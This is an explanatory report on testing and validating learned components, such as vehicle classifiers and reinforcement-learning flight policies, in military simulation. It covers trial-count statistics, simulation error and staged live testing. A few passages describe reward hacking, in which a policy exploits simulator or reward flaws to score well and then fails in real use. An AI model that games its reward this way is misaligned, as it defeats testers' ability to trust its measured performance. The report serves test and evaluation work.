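# Validating Learned Components in Simulation-Based Testing of AI-Enabled Military Systems

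## Learned components, simulation and the three meanings of validation

Military aircraft, vehicles, vessels and weapons increasingly contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules written by engineers. Before a force puts a learned component into service, somebody has to judge whether it works well enough. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, where testers run the component many times in artificial terrain, weather and combat. They can test situations that are too dangerous, too costly or too numerous for live trials, but they also have to determine how far the results hold in the real world.

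The vocabulary comes from machine learning, systems engineering and defence procurement, which sometimes use the same word for different things. "Validation" is the most confusing example. The official definitions below are American.

### Two learned components

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure. In machine learning, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers apply a process that extracts a procedure from many examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs. The result is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A function that recognises images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a single one generally has no clear meaning in terms of the task. Machine-learning engineers call the function a "model", but simulation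 specialists use that word for a representation of an aircraft or a battlefield. The terms "component" and "simulation" help avoid confusion.

An image classifier that identifies vehicles in drone pictures, for example, can be trained by supervised learning. Its developers collect photographs, and people label each one with the right answer, such as tank, truck or civilian car. A learning algorithm then runs the photographs through the classifier, compares the outputs with the labels, and computes a score called the objective function. It adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to improve the score, and repeats this until the score stops improving. The algorithm optimises only this score, so if the objective function penalises a missed tank and a false alarm equally, the classifier will reflect that balance, even if the commander would have weighted the two errors differently.

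The other example is a policy that flies an aircraft. A policy is a learned component that chooses actions based on what it observes. This one receives the altitude, speed and position of another aircraft, and outputs control inputs. Nobody can label each control movement as right or wrong, because it may become clear only after the engagement whether a turn was good. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. The policy flies repeatedly in a simulator, a reward function scores each flight (for example, points for getting behind the opponent and a heavy penalty for hitting the ground), and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to favour choices that led to higher total rewards.

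Often the total gives later rewards less weight. If a flight earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, its discounted score is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value; with γ at 0.99, for about 90%. A small change in one number can thus make the difference between a policy that grabs an early shot and a policy that gives it up for a better position.

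Neither component has a line-by-line specification that a reviewer could check. With conventional flight software, a reviewer can compare a requirement, such as a minimum altitude, with the lines of code that enforce it. By contrast, the code in a learned component does arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers can prove useful things about this code, such as that the layers of a network connect properly, and still not know whether the classifier will mistake a bus for a missile launcher. That depends on the parameters, which do not exist until training has run. The Department of Defense notes that the resulting behaviour may depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Training also involves chance, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns testers that several training runs on the same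 inputs may produce different models.

As a partial exception, mathematical methods can sometimes prove that a network never produces a particular hazardous output. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Such a proof requires analysts to state the hazard exactly, in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. They can do this for "Never command full nose-down below this altitude", but "Never mistake a bus for a launcher" is much harder to state because nobody has a formula for which pictures show a bus. For most of what these components do, a specification can set the result the buyer wants, but testers have to find out whether the component delivers it.

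### AI-enabled is not the same as autonomous

An AI-enabled system uses artificial intelligence for some or all of its operation. People give an autonomous system the authority to make decisions without human intervention, and AI is one way for the system to make those decisions.

A system can be AI-enabled or autonomous without being both. A classifier that draws boxes around vehicles on an analyst's screen makes the system AI-enabled, but the analyst still decides what to do. A drone that follows a route and lands by hand-written rules, with nobody at the controls, has some autonomy but no learned component. The flying policy is an example of both once it controls an aircraft without a pilot's approval for each manoeuvre. Autonomy also varies in breadth. The guidebook contrasts general navigation with the ability to parallel park.

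The distinction determines what testers have to examine. When the analyst is in place, they need to know how he responds to wrong boxes and whether months of correct ones have made him careless. Without the analyst, the system acts on the component's errors unless another part of it catches them.

### Three meanings of "validation"

Across systems engineering, verification means checking that something was built as specified, and validation means checking that it is good enough for its intended use. The machine-learning meaning of validation causes confusion because it has little to do with intended use.

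Machine-learning developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data for a final test and split the rest into a training set and a "validation set". They train on the former and use the latter to monitor learning and choose settings, such as the number of layers in a network. A common scheme is k-fold cross-validation. With k at five, the developers train on four fifths of the data, score the result on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for scoring. All of this is part of building the component, so "tuning data" would be a better name for the validation set. The best score on this set tends to overstate the component's performance, because the set comes from the same population as the training data and the developers have picked the version that did best on it.

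Military testers use "validation" differently, to mean checking whether a component performs well enough for the environment where a force will use it and the way the force plans to use it. A component can do well at its training task and still fail this test. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detection, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. The training itself would have worked, but the developers would have optimised a metric that did not match the mission.

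The remaining meaning concerns the simulation. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), validating a simulation means determining how accurately it represents the real world from the perspective of a specific intended use. A flight simulator with excellent aerodynamics and crude pictures of the ground, for example, may be good enough for testing a policy that reads only instruments but worthless for testing a classifier that reads images. Verification separately checks whether the program correctly implements its designers' equations, which it can do perfectly even when the equations are wrong. Accreditation, the official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose, rests on both checks and applies only to that purpose.

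A hypothetical case shows how the meanings can be confused. The developers of the vehicle classifier have few photographs of a certain tank in snow, so they produce most of their images with a rendering program. They tune the classifier on held-back images, half showing tanks and half other vehicles, and it gets 95% of each group right. Their report gives a "validated accuracy of 95%". An officer reading this may well conclude that the classifier is fit for service.

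Suppose only one in a hundred vehicles in the valley where the officer's unit operates is a tank. Of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are tanks, and the classifier finds 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, producing 495 false alarms. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about one in six. The officer drew a false conclusion from the developers' accurate figure, because a tuning score on a balanced set of pictures cannot show whether the component suits a place where tanks are rare.

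This also assumes that the rendered pictures were faithful. If real snow looks different through the drone's camera, the 95% may not hold for real images either. New pictures from the same rendering program would not expose the problem, since they would share the flaw. A component trained on synthetic data will work properly on real data only if the synthetic data have the relevant correlations of real data, and the Department of Defense concedes that typically neither developers nor operators know beforehand which correlations will matter. Somebody has to validate the simulation by comparing its output with real data.

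The danger is, if anything, greater for the flying policy, because training in a simulator lets the algorithm exploit the simulator's mistakes. Engineers call this reward hacking. The policy earns high rewards in training by exploiting flaws in the simulated world or the reward function, but is ineffective in operations. If the simulator has too little drag in steep turns, for example, training may well favour tactics that depend on steep turns. A tester who then evaluates the policy in the same simulator will record excellent performance.

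### Kinds of testing and kinds of simulation

Developmental testing takes place while a system is being built, mainly to find faults early enough to fix them. Testers measure what the system can do, where it fails and what risks follow, and they report the findings to the engineers and to the officials who manage the purchase. With the classifier, they might find that accuracy collapses in fog or that the objective function weights false alarms wrongly. Operational testing checks whether the finished system is fit for service under realistic conditions. It therefore examines the component inside the whole system, together with the people who use it, and the Department of Defense requires independent test data that the developers have never seen. The department's manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to reinforcement learning, so it covers the classifier but not the flying policy.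 The developmental guidebook also contains little on reinforcement learning. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) lists it among the additions planned for a second edition.

Defence testers classify simulations by whether the people and the systems in them are real. In live simulation, real people operate real systems, as when a crewed fighter flies a mock engagement against an aircraft controlled by the policy. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, as when a pilot in a cockpit on the ground fights the policy on a screen. In constructive simulation, the people are simulated too, so the policy can fight computer-controlled opponents overnight without supervision. These categories date from when people made the decisions, and a learned policy fits them a little awkwardly because the same software can fly in all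 three. Testers also mix the categories. For example, a real aircraft in empty sky may respond to simulated missiles, which lets a test team explore failures that would otherwise endanger the crew or the aircraft.

Under Department of Defense policy, digital engineering means developing and maintaining a system through connected digital models that serve as its authoritative description in every phase from definition to sustainment (Department of Defense, 2024). A digital twin is a virtual representation of a physical system that is continually updated with data from the real system (Department of Defense, 2026). Using either term for a model does not show that the model is accurate. If results from a digital twin are to replace live data in operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.102* (Department of Defense, 2024) requires the twin to be accredited like any other simulation.

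### The chain of inference

Suppose that the flying policy attempts 10,000 simulated intercepts and fails in 20. This shows only that one version of the policy failed in 0.2% of one set of runs. To conclude that the policy will fail about as rarely in service on a real aircraft, a tester needs two further premises. The first is that the simulation represents flight, sensors and opponents well enough for this purpose. The second is that the 10,000 scenarios adequately sample the operating space, meaning all the conditions, and combinations of conditions, in which the policy is expected to work.

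A little algebra shows why the two premises need separate support. Let O be the failure rate that the testers observed, R the failure rate in real use, and S the rate that the simulation would show if it could run every condition of real use in its true proportion. Then

R − O = (R − S) + (S − O)

The term R − S is the simulation error. It reflects the reality gap, the difference between how a component behaves in simulation and in the world. The term S − O is the sampling error. More runs reduce the sampling error if they come from the right parts of the operating space, but they do not change the simulation error. The two errors can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a few live flights that match the predicted rate provide less reassurance than they seem to.

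As an example of the sampling term, suppose that none of the 10,000 runs included icing, that ice forms on 5% of real flights, and that the policy fails on 10% of those flights. Even with a perfect simulation, the failure rate in use would be 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.002, or about 0.7%. This is more than three times the observed rate of 0.2%, and a million more runs without icing would not reveal the difference.

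The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, recommended a version of this chain in a 2016 study that the Department of Defense quotes in its guidebook. Testers would run thousands of cases in simulation, measure performance statistically against the standard, and then use live trials to check that real and modelled behaviour agree in the corner cases, the unusual combinations at the limits of what the system can do. The live trials would serve largely to test the simulation. But live data may be missing for those cases. If they are, and the system's behaviour may change abruptly from one condition to the next, the department's methods for working with sparse live data cannot validate the simulation, according to the guidebook.

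The chain also depends on the component in the simulator being the same as the one that will be deployed. Developers sometimes compress a network to fit the onboard computer, and a simulation may run the software on different processors or get the sensor timing slightly wrong. The guidebook recommends running the actual software on its intended operating system and processors, because any other arrangement risks missing important failures.

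## Why live trials cannot cover learned behaviour

A fully live trial flies the real component on a real aircraft, so it has no simulation error. In principle, a force could skip simulation and fly the intercept policy until everyone was satisfied with it. The rarer failures must be, the more flights this takes, and a short calculation gives the minimum.

### The number of failure-free trials

Suppose that the policy fails an intercept with probability p and that each flight is a separate draw, like the roll of a die. The policy succeeds in one flight with probability 1 − p, and in n flights running with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to show that failures are rarer than p has to ask how often a policy exactly that bad would get through n flights by luck. If she is willing to be fooled at most 5% of the time, her confidence C is 95%, and she needs

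(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. At 95% confidence, n is therefore about 3/p.

For comparison, the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). If the wing did nothing but test this one policy, with one trial per mission, it would need the following times:

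| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time at 1,900 missions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 2 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 19 months |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 1,600 years |

Live trials can therefore support modest claims, such as a 1% failure rate. That may be good enough for missed intercepts, but hardly for attacks on friendly aircraft.

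Good components can also fail this requirement. A policy that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing the required trials without a failure. If the tester allows for one failure, the number of trials required rises from 2,995 to about 4,740.

Developmental testing of the F-35 fighter, one of the largest flight-test campaigns, took more than 11 years and over 9,200 sorties, according to the U.S. Navy's *F-35 Completes Comprehensive Flight Test Program* (2018). If every sortie had been a flawless trial of one unchanged component, the campaign would have shown a failure probability below about one in 3,000. But the crews were testing three variants of the aircraft, and had to check its structure, sensors and weapons as well as its software. Only 33 of the tests measured mission effectiveness, according to Military Aerospace's *F-35 military aircraft completes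 comprehensive SDD phase flight tests*. Success in all 33 would support a failure probability below about 9%.

### What the formula assumes

The trials have to be independent. Ten passes over the same tank on one afternoon have the same light, dust and paint, so if the vehicle classifier gets one right, it will probably get the others right. A sortie may yield hundreds of pictures and still count as little more than one trial. For the same reason, the 65,000 test points that the F-35 crews flew amount to fewer than 65,000 independent trials.

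The trials also have to cover the conditions in which the system will be used, in the proportions in which they occur. Test teams usually pick days and places where they can fly safely and record good data, so the trial conditions are easier than those in war.

Finally, the component has to stay the same throughout the trials. The National Academies describe a cycle in which developers monitor fielded models, retrain them regularly and redeploy them. Strictly speaking, the count of test missions restarts with each new version. With an update every three months, even the whole 412th Test Wing could fly only about 475 test missions per version, enough for the 1% claim but far too few for the 0.1% claim. Retesting therefore raises the question of how much evidence can carry over from one version to the next.

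Real campaigns rarely meet all these conditions, but a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, defends the calculation as a best case. If the trials could not support a claim even with every condition constant and all the evidence relevant, the claim is certainly too optimistic. The same contributor thinks it more realistic to ask how much the trials add to what the developers could already claim, since nobody builds a vehicle without taking precautions first. Earlier evidence can reduce the number of trials needed, but using it requires further assumptions.

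### The same problem in software and cars

This difficulty predates learned components. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test flight-control and similar software against a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A program that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years.

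Extrapolating from the improvement as programmers fix faults still requires impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. Extending the trend to the required level meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps with programs that receive one input a day, but it helps less with a flight-control system, which handles ten or more a second. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right.

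Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

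*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers did.

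The comparison with cars makes military testing look more realistic than it is, because test cars drive in real traffic, where customers will use them, while a weapon meets its real conditions of use only in war.

### Why the conditions multiply

The number of flights the formula requires does not depend on how many different conditions the policy may meet. A random sample of 299 flights supports the 1% claim whether there are ten conditions or ten trillion, much as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one. But testers cannot draw a random sample of the missions in the next war, because they have no equivalent of the voter list that pollsters can use.

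An average failure rate may also hide the conditions in which a policy fails. If the policy always fails in one kind of weather, and that weather makes up 1% of flights, its overall failure rate may be only 1%. A commander who has to send a squadron out in that weather needs to know the failure rate for those conditions. To show a failure rate below 1% separately in each of 50 conditions, a tester needs 50 × 299 trials, or 14,950.

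Fifty is also a very small number of conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather factors, including humidity, illumination and sun angle. It adds eight for terrain, such as vegetation, surface hardness and snow, and seven for background and clutter, such as pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic. With only three settings each, these 25 factors would produce 3²⁵ combinations, or about 850 billion. That figure excludes enemy and friendly forces, whose numbers, distances and timing also vary. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily run to "billions to trillions of combinations".

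Simulation cannot try them all either, because 850 billion runs at one per second would take about 27,000 years. Some combinations are physically impossible and many others make no difference to the component, so testers can cover every pair or triple of settings instead. They still need a reason to believe that the untested combinations will not cause unexpected behaviour.

### Why learned components are harder to test

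With conventional aircraft, engineers can usually use physics to predict behaviour in untested conditions. If they measure the loads on a wing at two speeds, they can calculate the load at a speed in between, because they have a theory of how air behaves. A few hundred well-chosen flights can then support claims about thousands of other conditions.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that machine-learning systems often change their behaviour chaotically in response to small changes in input, and that testers have no underlying theory to justify interpolating between test points. For example, the vehicle classifier might recognise a tank from 800 metres and from 1,000 metres but miss it at 900 metres because a shadow falls across the turret in a way that the training pictures never showed.

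Ordinary programs can also fail at a single unusual value, but a reviewer can look for it in the code. A learned component may also mislead testers by succeeding for the wrong reason. In a hypothetical example from the Department of Defense, a vehicle stops at stop signs because it has learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would pass trials with ordinary stop signs, however many were run.

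It is often unclear whether a learned component behaved correctly. To use the formula, somebody must mark each trial as a success or a failure. This is easy when a classifier calls a bus a launcher, but harder when the flying policy breaks off an intercept because a second opponent has appeared. One instructor may call this a failure and another good judgement. If the graders disagree about one flight in 50, they cannot establish a failure rate of one in 1,000, however many flights they watch.

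More detailed requirements may not settle such disagreements. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything. They may well write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and that it "shall grasp the tool", which is an object. An exception for the tool is easy to add, but a list of everything else the arm should avoid will never be complete.

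Retraining is a further problem because it can produce a different model even from the same data. If developers find that the classifier misses tanks in snow, they can add pictures of snow and retrain it. The new version may do better in snow but worse in sand, even though the pictures of sand have not changed. A few systems may even keep learning in service. The Department of Defense notes that test results would then be only a snapshot of the system's performance.

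The worst problem for military testers is that an enemy chooses many of the conditions a component will face, and will look for ones that make it fail. Suppose a vehicle classifier fails on 0.1% of vehicles in ordinary use because one unusual pattern of camouflage netting defeats it. An enemy who discovers this can put that netting on every tank. The failure rate on those tanks could then approach 100%, even though the classifier has not changed and the testers' figure was correct for the conditions they sampled.

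According to the Department of Defense, data on how adversaries would behave in future conflicts are unavailable, and adversary nations conceal their tactics and mislead American observers. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and look for weaknesses. This helps, but if those people miss a weakness, testers still do not know how likely the enemy is to miss it too.

### Groups of autonomous systems

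When several autonomous systems work together, each is part of the others' operating conditions. Two aircraft form one pair that can interfere with each other, four form six pairs, and eight form 28, since m aircraft form m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

The number of possible combinations of aircraft states grows much faster than the number of aircraft. If each aircraft can be in any of ten states, such as searching, attacking or returning with a damaged sensor, eight aircraft have 100 million (10⁸) joint states. If the aircraft are identical and can swap roles, the total falls to 24,310, but only if it does not matter where each one is, and in an air battle it usually does.

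Testing aircraft one at a time will not reveal all the problems. Two drones on a collision course may each have a policy that reliably avoids obstacles, and neither may ever have hit anything in a solo trial. If both turn towards the same side, wait, and then both turn back, they may still hit each other. The Department of Defense warns of decision-making components that interact unpredictably, and says that developers so far have emerging standards only for describing simple shared tasks.

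Trials of groups are also expensive. The F-35's 33 mission-effectiveness tests included missions with up to eight aircraft, all flown by pilots who could notice a misunderstanding and talk it over. In the formula, a mission by eight aircraft counts as one trial of the group, even though it uses eight sorties.

### The comparison with human pilots

Air forces clear pilots to fly after a fairly small number of tests and do not require 2,995 faultless intercepts. By the formula alone, ten successful check flights would show only that a pilot's failure probability is below about 26%. Demanding so much more of a learned component may seem unfair.

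But an examiner also relies on the candidate's years of training under instructors, and on the air force's long experience of how people who pass such tests tend to perform afterwards. People also share a great deal of common sense. The Department of Defense observes that military plans traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because human operators can work them out. A pilot who has landed safely at several airfields will not mistake the next runway for a river because its concrete is a different colour. An examiner of a learned component has to test for mistakes like this, which no human candidate would make.

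A missed fault matters more in a flying policy than in a human pilot, because every aircraft that carries the same version has the fault, and an enemy who finds it once can use it against the whole fleet. A bad habit that an examiner misses in one pilot is limited to that pilot, and colleagues may notice it.

The objection is still partly valid against demands for near-perfection. The Department of Defense acknowledges that accidents with its systems kill several people every year even with highly trained operators. A force might reasonably accept a policy that fails no more often than its pilots do, and the guidebook recommends human performance as a baseline where suitable standards exist. But using a human baseline does not reduce the number of trials needed. If pilots fail one intercept in 1,000, showing that the policy does no worse takes the same 2,995 flights without a failure. The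 figure of 275 million miles for cars also came from a human benchmark.

A more useful lesson from human training is to grant permission in stages. Under task-based certification, which the Department of Defense compares to how operators qualify, a system first receives approval for a few specific tasks, then for more as evidence accumulates. The flying policy might start with daytime intercepts of a single unarmed aircraft over the sea. This restriction excludes most of the variation in weather, terrain and enemy tactics from the operating space, and makes it far easier to fly trials that resemble real use. The tester still needs about 3/p failure-free flights within this smaller space if she has no other evidence.

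## How a learned component is run inside a simulated test

In a simulated test, the learned component runs in a loop with models of the aircraft and its surroundings. The component outputs a decision, the models calculate its effects, and the component receives the results as input for its next decision. The example below follows the flying policy through one intercept, from the file that sets up the run to the rule that scores it. All numbers in the example are hypothetical.

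### One simulated intercept

The test team first writes the scenario, a file that fixes every starting condition. It places the policy's aircraft at 6,000 metres, flying at 250 metres per second, and an opponent 80 kilometres away, flying towards it at the same speed. It also sets the wind and cloud and limits the mission to ten minutes. The file includes a random seed, a number the computer uses to generate every chance event in the run, such as gusts and radar errors. The same seed and the same software should produce the same run each time, so engineers can repeat a failure until they find its cause.

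A platform model moves the aircraft. It takes the current state xₜ (position, speed, attitude and fuel), the policy's control input uₜ, and the weather wₜ from an environment model. From these it works out the forces and calculates the state a fraction of a second later:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Before the policy receives this state, a sensor model turns it into what the instruments would report, so the opponent's position arrives late, with errors, and sometimes not at all. Without this model, the policy would look better than it is. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that testers overestimate a system if they feed its components only ideal inputs, without the noise and delay of real hardware.

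The simulation also needs a model of the opponent. Johns Hopkins APL (2018), a university laboratory that does defence research, lists a "synthetic force generator" among the key needs of an autonomy test, along with sensor models and simulated actors. The simplest actors follow a fixed path. They are easy to run and repeatable, but they do not react to the interceptor, so the policy may beat them with an approach that any pilot would anticipate.

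Testers can either write a simplified imitation of the policy, which the Department of Defense calls a cognitive model, or connect the exact software that will fly. The department prefers the exact software where practical. In that case, an adapter has to give the software the same messages, in the same units and at the same rate, as the aircraft would. Small mismatches can spoil the test. For instance, Unity and Unreal Engine, two game engines that testers use to build simulations, handle rotations differently. If the adapter reverses a sign, the simulated aircraft will bank left when the policy commands a right turn, and the testers may blame the policy.

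At 20 decisions a second, the loop repeats 12,000 times in ten minutes. The log should record the true state and the observation the policy received at each step. If the policy turns away from the opponent, testers can check whether the radar model had lost the target or the policy output a poor action despite accurate data. The log should also include the random seed and the version of every model, or nobody will be able to repeat the run.

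A scoring rule then marks the run as a success or a failure. For example, the rule might require the policy to get behind the opponent within eight minutes, stay above 300 metres and never come within 150 metres of the other aircraft. The result depends on how often the log records the aircraft's positions. The two aircraft close at 500 metres per second when they approach head-on. With one record per second, the log may show them 250 metres apart before they pass and 250 metres apart afterwards, and a near-collision will be scored as safe. Recording all 20 steps in each second reduces the distance they close between records to 25 metres.

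The Department of Defense wants programmes to derive such criteria from the mission: which decisions the system must make, what it must know to make them, how to judge whether a decision was effective, and in which conditions. The scoring rule should also differ from the reward used in training, to guard against reward hacking.

Ownership of the simulation matters for the same reason. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe simulations as data generators, training environments and evaluation platforms for AI. One program can serve all three purposes, but testing a policy in its own training simulator would hide reward hacking. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulations to separate the evaluation from the developers' goals. This helps only if the government's simulation does not contain the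 developers' models.

### How many runs fit into a day

A simulation running at 50 times real time completes a ten-minute mission in 12 seconds, so one copy can complete 7,200 missions a day and 2,000 copies in parallel can complete 14.4 million. This is almost five times the 3 million failure-free trials needed to support a failure probability below one in a million. That probability would apply only to the simulated world and the testers' mix of scenarios.

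According to the Department of Defense, faster-than-real-time simulation on high-performance computers can examine a component "over trillions of scenarios". For full missions this looks very optimistic:

| Test, with 2,000 copies | Runs per day | Time for one trillion runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute mission at 50 times real time | 14.4 million | about 190 years |
| Ten-minute mission at real time | 288,000 | about 9,500 years |
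| One-second test at 50 times real time | 8.64 billion | about 116 days |

A programme would need about 380,000 copies running at 50 times real time to complete a trillion full missions in a year. At only one megabyte per run, the logs would total a million terabytes. Trillions of runs are more realistic for very short tests, such as whether the policy makes the right first turn from a given position, but a short test cannot reveal a mistake that builds up over several minutes.

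Some software cannot run at 50 times real time. The policy in the example has 50 milliseconds for each decision. If it needs 10 milliseconds on the laboratory's computers, the simulation can run at no more than five times real time, even if all the other models take no time. To run at 50 times real time, the policy would have to make each decision within one millisecond.

Running a simulation faster than real time can disrupt software that relies on the computer's own clock. For example, a policy's software may treat its radio link as lost after half a second without a message. If it measures that half-second with the computer's clock and the simulation runs at 50 times real time, 25 simulated seconds will pass before it reacts. Engineers can make the software read a simulated clock instead, and stop that clock while the policy computes. This fixes the timer, but every decision then takes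 no simulated time, so the test cannot show whether the policy is fast enough. The Department of Defense acknowledges that developers may optimise decision software to run only in real time, and that faster simulations of it may lose realism and value.

### From simulation to live trials

According to the Department of Defense, no single test method can produce enough evidence about an autonomous system. Methods that cover many conditions simplify those conditions, and the most accurate methods are too slow and expensive to cover many. The department therefore recommends a range of methods, and the main ones differ in how much of the simulation they replace with something real.

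In faster-than-real-time simulation, only the policy's software is real. Millions of runs can show, for example, that the policy tends to lose opponents who dive late, but they cannot reveal a problem the models leave out, such as interference between the aircraft's own radio and its radar.

Testers then move the policy to the processor, memory and network that it will use in the aircraft, and keep everything else simulated. Processor-in-the-loop testing, as this is called, mainly checks whether decisions arrive in time. If the policy has 50 milliseconds to decide, it might take 10 with one opponent in view but 80 with six. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft travels 20 metres in those 80 milliseconds while still following an old command. These tests have to run in real time, so a laboratory with ten flight computers can complete only 1,440 ten-minute missions a day. They also use the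 same aerodynamic and radar models as the earlier tests, with the same errors.

The next step is to connect simulators for the human operators. Testers can see whether a supervisor notices that the policy is chasing the wrong aircraft, and whether her confidence in the policy matches how often it is right. But she knows nobody can die in the simulator and can take part in only a few missions a day, so the tests will probably miss her rarer mistakes.

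After that, the policy can fly a real aircraft against simulated threats. The 412th Test Wing tested a system for this, called Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), on a small drone. TACE sits between the computer that makes the decisions and the autopilot, according to Thuloweit in *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*. It monitors the commands sent to the autopilot and sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the computer. Johns Hopkins APL, which developed TACE, says the system also provides mixed live and simulated surroundings and intervenes if the aircraft breaks a predefined constraint. Over three days of flights, the test team showed that TACE could redirect the drone to a safe area when it approached a virtual border, according to SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*.

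Such flights can expose errors in the models of wind, vibration and engine response. They reveal much less about the sensors, because a simulated opponent reflects no radar waves and does not appear on camera. The test system has to send the opponent's position to the policy as data, so a sensor model still replaces the radar. The watchdog can also make the policy look better than it is, because a flight ends safely when the watchdog turns the aircraft back at the border. The team has to count such a flight as a failure of the policy.

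In fully live developmental tests, a real aircraft flies against real targets on a closed range. This is the first stage at which the test includes the whole path from the radar echo to the movement of the control surfaces. The Department of Defense suggests working up to the final aircraft through cheaper or better-understood substitutes, starting with something as simple as a foam model aeroplane. However, the test team plans and controls what the system encounters, so the policy will be exposed to few unexpected situations, and safety rules exclude some of the most dangerous ones.

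Operational tests put the system into realistic wargames or training exercises with its operators and other forces. They can reveal, for instance, that the policy gets in the way of friendly aircraft whose pilots expect it to behave like a human wingman. They are the most accurate tests, but friendly forces still play the enemy, and an exercise with 30 intercepts is far too small to find rare failures.

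### The iterative test cycle

The Department of Defense recommends that testers repeat these stages in a cycle. They alternate between large, cheap batches of tests and a few accurate ones, and use the results of each to decide what to run next.

Suppose testers run a million simulated intercepts and vary how sharply the opponent turns. The policy succeeds in 99% of runs with turns below 4 g (four times the force of gravity) and almost always fails above 7 g. The boundary of good performance lies between these values, and at 5.5 g the policy succeeds about half the time.

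The department recommends concentrating the accurate tests near this boundary, since a test whose result everybody can predict provides little evidence. Information theory offers a way to measure the difference. If a test succeeds with probability p, the average information from its result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. By this measure, a flight at 5.5 g provides about twelve times as much information as a flight against gentle turns.

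However, p here comes from the simulation, which the flights are supposed to check. If the policy's real success rate against gentle turns is 60% rather than 99%, a team that flies only near the boundary won't discover this. Flying a few easy cases as well would be sensible. With a true rate of 60%, five such flights have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure.

Suppose the policy loses the opponent in all eight flights at 5.5 g. If the simulation were right, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 256. The Department of Defense says that such a conflict usually indicates a flaw in the assumptions or models behind the large batch, and that testers should find and fix it.

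To help locate the flaw, engineers can feed the control inputs from the flight logs into the platform model. If the simulated aircraft follows a different path from the real one, the platform model (or the wind data) is probably wrong. If the paths agree but the real radar lost the opponent where the simulated radar kept tracking it, the sensor model is the most likely cause. After the repair, the team has to run the large batch again, because the old boundary came from a faulty model. The team also needs separate evidence that the repaired model is accurate enough.

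When the accurate tests confirm the batch, the team widens the scope and starts another cycle. It might first test the vehicle classifier with its camera, then add the other perception components, then test the whole drone and finally a group of drones. The Department of Defense warns that even tests of the integrated system may not reveal every behaviour that emerges in operational use.

The cycle takes time, expertise and computing power, but the department expects it to save money overall because testers will run fewer expensive live tests in conditions where they learn nothing. That seems plausible if the first simulation is roughly right, but if it is badly wrong, testers will spend the first few cycles mostly testing and repairing it.

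### The Joint Digital Autonomy Range

Building all these models from scratch for every drone would be wasteful. The Department of Defense says that most of the few existing facilities for testing autonomy were each developed by and for a single programme. Its proposed Joint Digital Autonomy Range would be a reusable set of test tools for families of uncrewed vehicles that share a software framework. It would include AI libraries, validated models of vehicles, models of decisions, and run-time monitors that override unsafe actions. A team with a new drone could quickly start experiments on its requirements and components, without first building a simulation.

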